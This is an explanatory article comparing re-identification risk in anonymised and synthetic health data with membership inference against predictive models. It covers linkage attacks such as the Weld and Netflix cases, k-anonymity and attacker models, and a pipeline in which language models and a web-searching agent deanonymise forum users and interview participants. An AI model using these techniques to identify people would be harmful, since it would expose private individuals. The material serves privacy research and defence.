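# Re-identification risk in anonymised and synthetic data, compared with membership inference against predictive models

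## Three ways data about people is released, and what can leak from each

Re-identification and membership inference are two ways of learning about people from data that an organisation thought safe to share. Re-identification attaches a person's name to a released record that has no name on it. Membership inference reveals only that a person's record was among those used to produce a release. In most research on membership inference, the release is a predictive model, a program that learns from past records to predict an outcome for new cases. Statisticians have studied re-identification for decades, but membership inference drew wide attention only with machine learning because, according to *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025), it is quite often the only plausible attack on a model that outsiders can query but not inspect.

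Suppose a hospital keeps a table recording each patient's name, date of birth, sex, postcode, admission dates, diagnoses, drugs and blood results, and whether the patient returned within thirty days of going home. University researchers want to study those returns. The hospital can send them the table without the names, an artificial table that resembles the real one, or only a model that predicts which patients will return.

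### What the recipient sees

Every row in the table without names still describes a real patient. *Introduction to anonymisation*, published by the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), gives the example of a health authority that strips names and addresses from medical records. The records still include approximate dates and places of treatment, types of treatment and approximate ages, which may be enough to identify the patients.

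A hospital often replaces patients' names with codes so that it can follow each patient from one year's table to the next. This data is pseudonymised, meaning that anyone with the key to the codes, or enough other information, can still identify the patients. Anonymised data has to meet a harder standard: nobody reasonably likely to try could identify the people in it. The ICO warns that organisations commonly call a dataset anonymised when it is only pseudonymised, and may then wrongly assume that data protection law no longer applies. Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of EU data protection authorities, the same patient records can be personal data when the hospital holds them and anonymous when held by a research institute with no realistic means of identifying anyone.

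To make a synthetic table, the hospital fits a statistical model to the real records. The model captures patterns such as the spread of ages and how kidney function varies with age. The hospital then draws artificial records from the model, and the recipient sees a table with the same columns as the real one, filled with plausible but invented patients.

Johann, Otte and colleagues (2024), in *Anonymize or synthesize?*, made both kinds of table from the same heart patients. They started with 2,441 records from a multi-centre study, of which 1,326 were complete enough to compute one standard heart-failure risk score. For the anonymised table, they blurred values until every patient looked the same as at least one other, replacing numbers with the average of a cluster of similar numbers and allowing neighbouring grades of severity to be merged. They also removed two records, which left 1,324.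 For the synthetic table, they trained four kinds of generating model, kept the one that best reproduced the columns and the relations between pairs of columns, and sampled as many new patients from it as they liked. Each anonymised row is a coarse version of a real patient's record, while the synthetic rows are more varied and detailed and by design correspond to no particular patient.

In partially synthetic data, the hospital keeps the real rows and puts artificial values only in the columns it regards as sensitive. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues point out in their 2024 review, *Anonymization*, that the columns that stay real can still be used to identify the patient. The term "synthetic data" on its own normally means fully artificial data.

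With the model, the recipient sees no rows. If the hospital runs the model on its own server, the researchers type in a patient's details and get back a prediction, perhaps a 31 per cent chance of readmission. If it hands over the model file, they also get the parameters, which are the numbers the model computes with. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), written for staff who decide whether a model may leave a secure facility, lists what else the file can hold. It includes the settings the developer chose, sometimes the names of the variables, and sometimes the state training had reached when it stopped. Some types of model also contain training records. A nearest-neighbour model needs them because it makes a prediction for a new patient by looking up the most similar old ones, and a support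 vector machine keeps part of its training data too. A researcher who does not know this could export patient records without realising it.

### Record-level and aggregate releases

Gadotti and colleagues divide releases into record-level data, which contains individual records, and aggregate data, which combines information across people. The table without names is record-level. Averages and counts are aggregate, and so, on their account, are trained models and synthetic tables. A synthetic table is designed to look like record-level data, but the hospital samples its rows from a model that combines information from many patients, so no row corresponds to a particular patient.

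Gadotti and colleagues judge that aggregation generally makes a release much harder to attack but does not make it anonymous. In an EDPB example, a company publishes the combined salary of its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report also lists six engineers, five of whom form a team with a salary bill of €480,000. Neither document contains anyone's salary, but a reader of both can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. Hospital counts for overlapping groups of patients can leak information in the same way. Gadotti and colleagues acknowledge that the line between aggregate and record-level data is informal, because if someone could rebuild every original record from published counts, it would be hard to say what made the counts aggregate.

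The distinction is still useful because an attacker has to work differently in each case. Someone with the hospital's real rows can look for one that fits a person they know about. Linkage attacks do this by matching rows to a source that has names. Someone with only a model has no rows to search and must infer what they can from its behaviour. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, regards this as a fundamental difference between releasing a model and releasing its training data, and objects to rules that treat the two as equally risky. The law may still apply to models, though, because a model that can reveal who was in its training set may itself count as personal data, according to *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data*.

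### Quasi-identifiers

When a row is traced back to a person, it is usually through a combination of ordinary facts. A quasi-identifier is an attribute, such as birth date, sex or postcode, that does not identify anyone by itself but can do so together with others. The EDPB gives the example of a street under a camera, where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit has a dog. In the hospital's table, many patients share a postcode, about half are women, and some share a birth date, but the three facts together will often fit only one row. Public registers such as electoral rolls may list the same facts alongside names.

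Singling out means isolating one person's record from all the others, and it does not require a name. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding that a dataset contains only one Colombian woman over 60 who is fluent in Mandarin. Someone who then uses outside information to find her name has re-identified her.

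Quasi-identifiers are harder to pick out than their definition suggests. Domingo-Ferrer separates them from identifiers, such as passport numbers, which no one should release, and from confidential attributes, such as income or a diagnosis. But a patient's sister may already know the diagnosis, and a colleague who covered the patient's shifts may know the admission dates. Gadotti and colleagues link the term to what an attacker might know about the target, the person the attacker is interested in, and note that the literature does not define the term consistently. For some data, such as a list of everything a person has bought, they think it may be impossible to establish in advance which items an outsider knows. The same seems true of a long medical history.

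### Identity, attribute and membership disclosure

Suppose the target is a patient called Ruth, and the attacker is someone she works with.

The colleague knows Ruth's birth date, sex and postcode, finds the one row in the nameless table that matches them, and correctly concludes that it is hers. This outcome of a successful re-identification is called identity disclosure. Johann and colleagues mention that it could also happen if a reader of cardiology records recognises a prominent patient.

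Attribute disclosure means learning something new about Ruth from the release, with or without finding her record. The colleague might find her row and read that she also takes medication for depression. Or the colleague might only narrow the search to five rows that could be hers, and see that all five patients have severe heart failure. Domingo-Ferrer uses the second kind of case to show that identity and attribute disclosure can occur independently. The colleague could also find Ruth's row and learn nothing new because it contains nothing confidential.

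In membership disclosure, the colleague learns only that Ruth's record was in the data behind the release. How much this reveals depends on whose records the data contains. If the hospital trained its readmission model on everyone it admitted, the colleague learns that Ruth was once an inpatient. If it trained the model on patients of its heart-failure clinic, the colleague learns her diagnosis, even if the data has no diagnosis column. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) give HIV and addiction treatment as similar examples in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*. Membership in a national census is no secret, because everybody is in it.

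Domingo-Ferrer argues that membership disclosure is therefore the weakest of the three kinds of disclosure, except for groups whose members share a sensitive condition. That exception is large for hospitals, because much medical data comes from patients selected for having a particular disease.

The colleague can learn some things about Ruth from a release without any disclosure. Suppose the model predicts a high risk of return for women of her age with her blood results. The colleague can apply that to Ruth and will probably be right, whether or not her record was in the training data. The EDPB has a way to distinguish such inferences from disclosures. Let D be the hospital's data, D′ the same data without Ruth's record, and A the process that produces the release. If a conclusion about Ruth follows equally well from A(D) and A(D′), it rests on what is true of patients in general, but if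 it follows only from A(D), it rests on her record.

Membership inference relies on the same comparison. Kulynych and colleagues describe the strongest form of the attack as a hypothesis test of whether the release came from the data with the target's record or the data without it. If A(D) and A(D′) are indistinguishable, nobody can infer that Ruth was a member.

### How training leaves traces of single patients

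Although a predictive model is meant to learn what thousands of patients have in common, the way it is trained can cause it to leak information about one of them.

Training means adjusting a model's parameters until its predictions fit past cases. A logistic regression, one of the simplest readmission models, typically has one weight for each input, such as age, kidney function or the number of earlier admissions. The computer starts with arbitrary weights and makes predictions for patients whose outcome the hospital already knows. It measures the errors, shifts the weights slightly to reduce them, and repeats this many times. Neural networks learn in a similar way, but their weights are on the connections between units, and there may be millions of them.

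Every record therefore affects the model's weights. If Ruth resembles hundreds of other patients, her record makes little difference, because theirs would have produced about the same weights without it. If she is the only patient in her thirties with a rare inherited heart disease, no other record has the same effect. A model with enough parameters can fit her record individually, and may end up more confident about her than if it had been trained without her record. Membership attacks look for differences of this kind.

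When a model does this on a large scale, it overfits, meaning it performs much better on the records it learned from than on new ones from the same population. Developers check for this by holding some records back from training. If the readmission model is correct for 94 of every 100 patients it was trained on and 71 of every 100 held back, the gap is 23 percentage points. Jebreel and colleagues count a model as not overfitted if the gap is at most 10 points, a limit they call permissive. Domingo-Ferrer adds that a very large model trained on a small dataset can overfit early, so stopping training sooner may not prevent it.

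A model with a small gap can still hold traces of individual patients, because the gap is an average over all of them. Gadotti and colleagues conclude that models with very many parameters may memorise at least a few records, especially rare ones. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that a model may need to memorise some records to perform best when many cases are unusual, as they are in a hospital.

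### The question the two risks raise

A hospital can infer little about membership inference risk from a low re-identification score, or the reverse, though a hospital that has measured only one will be tempted to use that figure for both.

The scores measure different things, which is part of the answer. Re-identification risk in a table depends largely on how many patients share each combination of quasi-identifiers, and on what outsiders know. Membership inference risk depends on how much one patient's record changed the release. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on disclosure from synthetic data, reports that a fully synthetic table typically carries a low risk of identity disclosure because its rows do not literally represent individuals. Someone can still infer from such a table who was in the original data, as Johann and colleagues point out. A table of every patient in a region, with names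 removed, leaves no membership to infer, but most of its rows may still be unique.

Kulynych and colleagues prove, however, that a mathematical limit on the strongest possible membership attack also limits how often re-identification can succeed. Differential privacy provides such a limit by restricting how much one person's record can change the probability of any output. The usual membership score provides no such limit, because it only measures how well one attack did against one model. A stronger attack, or the same attack on a patient like Ruth, may do better.

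## How records without names are linked back to people

A linkage attack on the hospital's table of unnamed records starts with a second source that contains names, such as an electoral roll, a staff list, a newspaper report or what a neighbour happens to know.

Suppose the attacker has a voter list with the name, address, sex and birth date of every registered voter in Ruth's town. The list and the hospital's table both include birth date, sex and postcode. The attacker finds Ruth on the list and searches the table for rows with the same three values. If only one row fits, and no other voter has those values, the attacker has a match.

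The match may still be wrong, because another woman in the same postcode may share Ruth's birth date. If that woman was the patient and never registered to vote, the attacker has attached Ruth's name to the wrong person's record. To rule this out, the attacker has to know that the combination of postcode, birth date and sex is unique among everyone the table could describe, and a voter list covers only some of them. The attacker can also miss a true match if Ruth has moved house or a clerk mistyped her birth date. If the match is right, the attacker learns whatever else is in the row.

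### Governor Weld and the voter list

The most famous linkage attack dates from 1997. The Group Insurance Commission, a Massachusetts agency, had given researchers hospital data on state employees with the names removed, and the governor, William Weld, had assured the public that this protected patients. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, set out to find Weld's own record. Barth-Jones (2012) recounts in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that Sweeney knew Weld lived in Cambridge and bought the city's voter list for twenty dollars. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. She sent Weld's health records, with diagnoses and prescriptions, to his office.

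Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, explains why sex, ZIP code and birth date are often enough to identify someone. The Cambridge voter list covered two sexes, five ZIP codes and about a hundred years of birth dates, which makes 2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters. With nearly seven possible combinations per voter, many voters will have one that nobody else shares. Massachusetts was not unusual in releasing these details. Illinois distributed hospital data with each patient's full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code, along with the dates of admission and discharge.

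Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87 per cent, were probably unique on birth date, sex and ZIP code. The figure was 53 per cent with town in place of ZIP code, and 18 per cent with county. The census did not publish birthdays, so she inferred uniqueness from the number of people in each age group in each ZIP code. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a web page where people can check their own combination, describes 87 per cent as an upper limit.

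Sweeney's estimate of the share of Americans who are unique by sex, date of birth and ZIP code does seem too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation with finer data, using the number of men and women of each age in about 33,000 ZIP code areas. If n people of the same sex and age live in one area, and births fall evenly over the year, the chance that none of the others shares a given person's birthday is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. That is 94 per cent for a group of 25 and 25 per cent for a group of 500. Adding up over the whole country, Golle found that 63 per cent of Americans were unique in 2000 and 61 per cent in 1990. He could not explain why Sweeney's figure was different, because her paper did not give enough detail, but he suspected the 1990 tables, which give ages by ZIP code only in coarse bands.

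Golle also calculated how many people are unique without the full date of birth. With only sex, ZIP code and year of birth, 0.2 per cent of people are unique, and the typical American under 50 shares the combination with about 200 others. Adding the month of birth raises the unique share to 4.2 per cent.

To identify someone who is unique in the population, an attacker still needs to find them in a source with names. Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, objects to the Weld story on this point. The voter list held 54,805 people when Cambridge had roughly 99,000, so about 45 per cent of residents, children included, were missing from it. Sweeney could see that no other man on the list shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code, but a man missing from the list might have. Barth-Jones applies the birthday formula to the 174 men aged 50 whom the 2000 census counted in that ZIP code, and gets a 62 per cent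 chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday. If there were 150 such men, the chance is 66 per cent. On these numbers, the voter list alone gave about a one-in-three chance of a mistake.

The calculation understates the strength of the match because it counts all 173 other men, although the list had already ruled out those who were registered. By Barth-Jones's own estimate, about 35 per cent of Cambridge adults were unregistered. That leaves about 61 men who could have shared Weld's birthday without appearing on the list, and an 85 per cent chance that none did. The objection still holds in a weaker form, since a unique match in an incomplete list is good evidence but not proof.

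Barth-Jones also points out that Weld could have been identified without the list. He had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996, in front of cameras. Newspapers named the hospital and reported that he had a stress test and went home the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone with the insurance data could have found a man of his age with that stay. Barth-Jones considers Weld an exception, because an attacker would not normally know that a random target was in the data, let alone when and why they were in hospital. But a colleague or an ex-husband often does know these things about an ordinary patient.

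Two later tests show how much success depends on the detail in the release. In 2011, a team working for the US health department tried to re-identify about 15,000 hospital records that the hospital system had stripped under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The law's standard method allows only the year of birth and, in most places, the first three digits of the ZIP code. The team used an expensive commercial database instead of a voter list. The hospital system checked the team's matches against the real names, and Barth-Jones reports that two were correct. In Sweeney's later test, her team reviewed 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes people's DNA without their names. About 579 had given a birth date, sex and ZIP code. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), she named 241 of them, or 42 per cent, and the project confirmed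 97 per cent of the names, allowing for nicknames. When birth dates are exact, then, being missing from public lists can protect people from being found, but it does not seem to cause many false matches.

### Ratings and movements

The hospital could deal with the voter-list attack by releasing only years of birth and large postcode areas. That works because the attacker relies on three columns that the hospital can identify in advance. Records of behaviour, such as web searches or films watched, have no fixed set of quasi-identifiers.

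Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, attacked the dated ratings of 500,000 Netflix subscribers. Netflix, then a film rental company, had published the ratings without names for a contest to predict what people would like. Each subscriber had rated only a few of the thousands of films. Hundreds of people may have given a particular film four stars, so that rating alone identifies no one. But most of the ratings were for films that few others had rated, and two subscribers rarely rated the same set of films. The vast majority of records had no similar record in the data.

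The publisher cannot easily remove this risk. If Netflix had kept only the most popular films, it would have discarded most of the data. Altering the ratings until every subscriber looked like several others would have defeated the purpose of the contest, which depended on differences in people's tastes.

The attack begins with a handful of films that the target is known to have seen, with rough dates and rough opinions. The attacker gives every record in the release a score:

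score = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. The term sᵢ is 1 if the record contains film i with a similar rating and date, and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ makes films with fewer ratings count for more. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack for comparison in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* and give the weight as 1/log(nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of people who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The attacker accepts the best-scoring record if its lead over the runner-up is large relative to the spread of all the scores, and otherwise makes no guess. An attacker with time to investigate further can instead keep a short list of likely records.

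Because the score is a sum, it tolerates mistakes. The attacker's dates can be two weeks out, and some of the ratings can be wrong. Narayanan and Shmatikov needed between two and eight ratings per person. They also used reviews on IMDb, the public film database, to find the Netflix records of known users, and inferred the users' apparent political preferences from the other films in those records. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that the attack could re-identify close to 90 per cent of people.

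The Netflix release held only about one in eight of the company's subscribers, so the target was usually missing from it. A similar gap weakened the match in Cambridge, but it matters much less here because a record that agrees with the target on several obscure films at about the right dates is very unlikely to belong to somebody else. In their retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) trace the core idea back at least sixty years. They explain that a few facts can together identify someone even if none does so alone. A long medical history has the same structure, with uncommon diagnoses in place of obscure films.

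Movements are even more distinctive. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people, which showed the hour of each contact with the network and roughly where the person was. They picked a few of these place-and-time points at random from each person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained them all. Four points singled out 95 per cent of people. An attacker could collect four points from geotagged posts, or by watching someone make calls.

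The figure measures how many people could be singled out. To name one of them, an attacker still has to know where that person was on four occasions. The figure also varies with the population. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points single out nearly 75 per cent of people in phone data from Shenzhen, where many users made few calls.

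Another objection was that 1.5 million people is a small sample. The health data researcher Khaled El Emam argued that in a dataset of some 20 million, four points would single out only about 1 per cent. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the argument on three months of phone data from a million people. Four points singled out 98 per cent of them, and two points 69 per cent. With three points, the share fell only from 98 to 93 per cent as the sample grew from 100,000 people to the full million. El Emam's method assumes that everyone who is not unique shares an identical record with exactly one other person, and Farzanehfar and colleagues prove that this assumption always gives the lowest possible estimate. Applied to two points and their data on 200,000 people, the method predicted that 30 per cent of the million would be unique, but about 70 per cent were.

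Their model estimates that four points would single out 93 per cent of people in a country of 60 million. The model extrapolates from a dataset sixty times smaller, so the lower limit that they prove mathematically is more reliable. That limit is 22 per cent for four points and 87 per cent for five, both far above 1 per cent.

### Language models and ordinary writing

All these attacks need data in columns, which forum comments don't have. A determined investigator could work out who had written a set of anonymous posts by reading them, but this took hours, so until recently it was worth doing only for important targets. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now do the reading. Lermen and colleagues tested how well models from late 2025 do this.

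The attack has four stages. First, a language model extracts details from all of an account's posts that might help identify its owner, such as their city, profession, hobbies, opinions and things mentioned in passing. Next, the attacker converts each summary into a long list of numbers, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and uses these to search a large pool of profiles for the closest matches. In the third stage, a model compares the most likely candidates with the target in detail and picks one or none. Finally, the attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and discards those below a chosen cut-off. The method resembles the Netflix attack, but uses a model to turn prose into data before the search and to judge the closest matches after it.

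Lermen and colleagues report two numbers for each test. Recall is the share of people with a true match in the pool whom the attack correctly identifies. Precision is the share of the attack's guesses that are right. Both are needed to judge an attack, because an attacker can raise precision by guessing less often, but this lowers recall. In one test, the researchers tried to find the accounts of 987 people with LinkedIn profiles, which give a person's name and career, among 89,000 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. At 90 per cent precision, recall was 55 per cent, which means the attack correctly identified about 540 people, wrongly identified about 60, and made no guess for nearly 390.

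The table gives recall at 90 per cent precision for the three main tests. The older method adapts the Netflix attack. Reddit is a large collection of discussion forums.

| What the attack had to match | People to find | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | 89,000 | 0.1% | 54–55% |
| Earlier and later halves of a Reddit user's comments | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 67.3% |
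| A Reddit user's posts in a general film forum to their posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 9,781 | near 0% | 8.5% |

Recall in the LinkedIn test rose to 68 per cent when the pool was cut to 1,000 candidates, and to 82 per cent with 100. With the full pool, recall was still 45 per cent at 99 per cent precision. The film test was harder because the attack could use only opinions about films, and nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. Among users who had mentioned ten or more films in both, recall was 48 per cent.

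The older method does badly partly because it was built for a different kind of data. Here it had to work with details such as whether a profile mentioned Python or Google, or which forums someone had posted in. Language models use the same kinds of clues as a human investigator, but more cheaply. When Lermen and colleagues let a model search the web by itself for the people behind 338 Hacker News profiles, it named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for one to four dollars per profile.

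The researchers needed people whose identity was already public so that they could check whether a guess was right. The Hacker News users had linked their own LinkedIn pages, and the researchers used a model to delete the links, names and other direct identifiers. People who link to their LinkedIn pages are probably less careful than people who want to stay hidden. The Reddit users had at least 200 comments spread over three years or more, and the two halves of one person's history may resemble each other more than a main account and a secret one do. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for these reasons, but maintain that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts.

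A further difficulty is that in the main tests every target had a match somewhere in the pool. A real attacker cannot count on that. Let π be the share of targets who have a match, T the recall, W the share of those targets for whom the attack picks the wrong person, and F the share of the remaining targets, those with no match, for whom it names someone anyway. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

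Suppose an attack links half of the targets who have a match in the data to the right record (T = 0.5) and 5 per cent of them to a wrong one (W = 0.05). It also links 5 per cent of the targets who have no match to some record (F = 0.05). If every target has a match, 91 per cent of the attack's guesses are right. If only one target in a hundred has a match, 9 per cent are right, because most of the guesses are about people with no match. To be right more often, the attacker has to raise the cut-off for accepting a match, and so identifies fewer people.

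Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 people with no match and estimated that recall at 90 per cent precision would stay around 9 per cent even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is less reliable than it looks, because 90 per cent precision would then require fewer than about one false guess per million unmatched people, and a test on 5,000 of them cannot measure a rate that low. The results for targets who do have a match are much more reliable.

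One of the tests used data that an organisation had actually tried to protect. Anthropic, an AI company, had published transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, with some details removed. Lermen and colleagues ran their web-searching model on the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 and abstained or refused for the other 22. The researchers checked the names by hand, judged nine correct and found that the transcripts contradicted the other two. They therefore count at least 9 of the 125 participants as re-identified, but nobody has confirmed the names, and the true number could be lower if any of the nine judgements is wrong. Tianshi Li had already matched six of 24 scientists in the same transcripts by comparing the projects they described with published papers. Deleting names and employers gives little protection when a person has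 spent half an hour describing their own work.

### Letters about patients

Hospitals hold a great deal of ordinary writing, such as scan reports and discharge letters. In *The Text Beside the Image* (October 2026), the computer scientist Andreas Maier writes that, with enough programs looking for names, pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe". He spends the rest of the article adding important qualifications to that claim.

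The evidence is in a preprint with the same main title. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen programs over each document and replaced everything that at least one of them marked as an identifier. They used 400 German discharge letters, 1,268 court judgments, 5,994 news articles and other texts in three languages, and 58,636 e-mails from the collapsed energy company Enron. In one version they replaced each name with a realistic invented one, using the same substitute whenever that name recurred. In another they replaced names with a neutral label indicating a person's name.

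The programs missed one of the 2,800 mentions of a person in the 270 patients' discharge letters, but they also marked about 13 per cent of the words that were not identifiers.

Maier and colleagues then attacked the results in three ways:

- They tried to match the commonest invented names with the commonest real ones, using a public list of name frequencies. This identified nobody in any of the four collections.
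- They compared the words around a replaced name with the words around the same person in other documents, to see whether the right person came out as the closest match. On the e-mails this worked 72 per cent of the time before replacement and 0.93 per cent after it. An attacker who could train on labelled examples reached 3.94 per cent, against a chance rate of 0.03.
- They gave a language model one marked mention and ten candidate names. In the court judgments it picked the right name almost every time from the original text, 11 per cent of the time when an invented name stood there, and 34 per cent of the time with a neutral label. The researchers suspect that the model had met the judgments in training and remembered who was in them, while an invented name threw it off. On the discharge letters, which are not freely available, it did no better than chance with either.

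The e-mail result is the most convincing because the attack clearly worked on the original text and mostly failed afterwards. When Maier and colleagues replaced only what two programs agreed on, the number of names left visible rose from 152 to 1,816 and the matching attack succeeded five times as often. Missing a name in text prepared for release therefore does more damage than replacing one clumsily.

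The result on the letters is less informative. The matching attack identified nobody in its plain form, and with training it succeeded for 0.71 per cent of 138 targets, which is about one person. But it succeeded for only 2.73 per cent even before any names were replaced. More than half of the patients appeared in a single letter, which left nothing to compare, and discharge letters use much the same phrases about everyone. Maier and colleagues attribute the near-zero figures more to the letters than to the protection. The patients' own names had also been removed before the study, and the researchers inserted new ones so that the programs would have something to find.

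The letters of 13.3 per cent of patients still contained at least one identifier, of any type, that the programs were supposed to replace. The researchers also deliberately left all dates unchanged, including dates of admission, which newspapers printed along with the diagnosis in Governor Weld's case. Dates make up 85 per cent of the identifying words marked in the letters, and the researchers warn that a real release would have to shift them.

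Surrogator, a tool that replaces real details in clinical texts with invented ones, performed similarly well in a test reported by the Medizininformatik-Initiative, a German programme for the research use of hospital data. A language model used to trace the altered texts did no better than random guessing.

Replacing names offers little protection against an attacker who has the originals. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) describes how an attacker can search the source collection for a phrase from a de-identified document. A few consecutive words are often enough to find the original. For patient letters, the attacker would have to be an insider, such as a clerk with access to the hospital's files, but court judgments are often public.

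Maier and colleagues tested whether an attacker could undo the replacement of a name from the words around it, from how often it occurs, or from a list of ten. None of their attackers searched for a person using the other details in a record, such as a woman in her thirties with a rare inherited heart disease who teaches at a school in a particular town and spent the second week of March in hospital. Lermen's web-searching model did search for the scientists in this way, and it never needed to find a missed name. It is hard to guess how often it would succeed with discharge letters. Most patients do not publish papers about their illness, so there is less to match them with, but some do write about it online.

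## How the risk of identity disclosure is measured

Before the hospital releases its table, it needs to estimate how likely an outsider is to match a row to the right person. According to *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023), a guide to releasing medical scans, an organisation can calculate how unusual each record is, or imitate an attacker and try to match records to people. In both cases, "risk" means only the probability of a match, so a table of flu vaccinations and a table of HIV tests can have the same risk even though a match in the HIV table would do much more harm.

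### Equivalence classes and k-anonymity

The first step is to sort the rows into equivalence classes, which are groups of rows that share the same values on all quasi-identifiers. If the hospital treats age band, sex and district as the quasi-identifiers, all the women in their thirties from the northern district form one class, whatever their diagnoses. Someone who knows only those three facts about Ruth cannot tell her row from the others in her class.

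In 1998 Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed k-anonymity, which requires every class in a table to have at least k rows. To achieve this, the hospital generalises values, for example by replacing a birth date with a ten-year age band, and suppresses rows or values that still stand out. Johann and colleagues' anonymised table of heart patients was 2-anonymous, since every patient looked the same as at least one other.

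*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* calls *k*-anonymity a privacy model, meaning that the organisation sets a condition in advance and alters the data until it holds. The organisation may then not need to measure the risk afterwards. This is useful only if the condition limits the risk that matters, and whether it does depends on what the attacker knows.

### Prosecutors, journalists and marketers

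Suppose the release has twelve rows in four classes. In the table below, k is the number of rows in a class, and K is the number of people in the whole region who share that class's age band, sex and district.

| Class | k | K | 1/k | 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in their thirties, north | 1 | 20 | 100% | 5% |
| Men in their forties, north | 2 | 50 | 50% | 2% |
| Women in their sixties, south | 4 | 100 | 25% | 1% |
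| Men in their seventies, south | 5 | 250 | 20% | 0.4% |

*Protecting Privacy Using k-Anonymity* (El Emam and Dankar, 2008) describes an attacker called the prosecutor, who knows that a particular person is in the data and wants to find that person's row. If k rows share that person's identifying details, the chance of picking the right one is 1/k. Ruth is the only woman in her thirties from the north, so her risk is 100 per cent. The hospital cannot know in advance whom a prosecutor will look for, so it has to plan for the smallest group of matching rows. In a 5-anonymous table, the risk is at most one in five.

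The journalist is an attacker who wants to embarrass the organisation that released the data and does not care whom they identify. They do not know who is in the data, so they pick a row and look for the person in a list of the population, such as a voter list. Ruth's row fits K = 20 women in the region, so the chance of naming the right one is 1/K, or 5 per cent. The name suits at least one real case, in which a national broadcaster in Canada traced a 26-year-old student's record in a public database of adverse drug reactions and reported the student's death.

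Dankar and El Emam (2010), in *A method for evaluating marketer re-identification risk*, added an attacker, the marketer, who wants as many matches as possible and cares only about the overall success rate. If the marketer has a list of the twelve patients' names, ages, sexes and districts, and assigns names to rows at random within each class, each guess in a class of k rows has a 1/k chance of being correct. The marketer can therefore expect one correct match per class, which here is four in twelve, or 33 per cent. The expected success rate is the number of classes divided by the number of rows. If the marketer has only a list of the whole region, the expected number of correct matches is the sum of k/K over the classes, where K is the number of people in the region who belong to the class. Here that is 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.15, or about 1 per cent of the rows.

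The hospital could merge the two smallest classes into one of three people, described only as adults aged 30 to 49 from the north. The prosecutor's best chance then falls from 100 to 33 per cent, and the marketer's rate from 33 to 25 per cent, but researchers can no longer compare young women with middle-aged men. The marketer's rate falls by much less than Ruth's risk because it is an average over twelve people, which makes it a poor measure of any one person's risk.

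The gap between 1/k and 1/K can cause researchers to lose useful data. In one of El Emam and Dankar's examples, an organisation made a table of 14 patients 2-anonymous, accepting a risk of one in two, by putting ages into ten-year bands and deleting three rows. But the attacker's list of 31 people had at least four in every class, so a journalist's chance of identifying a patient was at most one in four. If the organisation had required at least two matching people on the list, instead of two matching rows in its table, five-year bands would have kept the risk at one in two without deleting any rows. El Emam and Dankar then drew thousands of samples from lists of doctors, veterans and road deaths. They found that k-anonymity consistently removed more detail than was needed to protect against a journalist's attack, most of all when the release covered a small share of the population.

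Organisations rarely have such a list. El Emam and Dankar report that building one for a single profession in Canada cost at least $150,000. Canadian law allows the use of voter lists only for elections, though an attacker may ignore this restriction.

1/K is also only the chance that a single guess is right. El Emam, Dankar and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports*, distinguish a mildly motivated attacker, who checks one candidate and stops, from a highly motivated one, who checks them all and is limited only by cost. If 20 women fit Ruth's row, a highly motivated attacker could telephone all of them in a few days. A colleague who knows that Ruth was in hospital is a prosecutor from the start, so K doesn't protect Ruth.

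### Estimating uniqueness from a sample

A hospital that wants to use 1/K has to estimate K, because it has records only of its own patients. A row that is unique in the release may not be unique in the region. Barth-Jones raised this objection to the Weld match, and defenders of anonymised data have often relied on it.

Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, accept that a row unique in the release may not be unique in the population, but they see little protection in this. If the attacker knows that the target is in the data, a row that is unique in the release is enough. The attacker may also have some other reason to believe that a combination of attributes is unique in the population. A match can also be correct even if the attacker cannot be sure of it.

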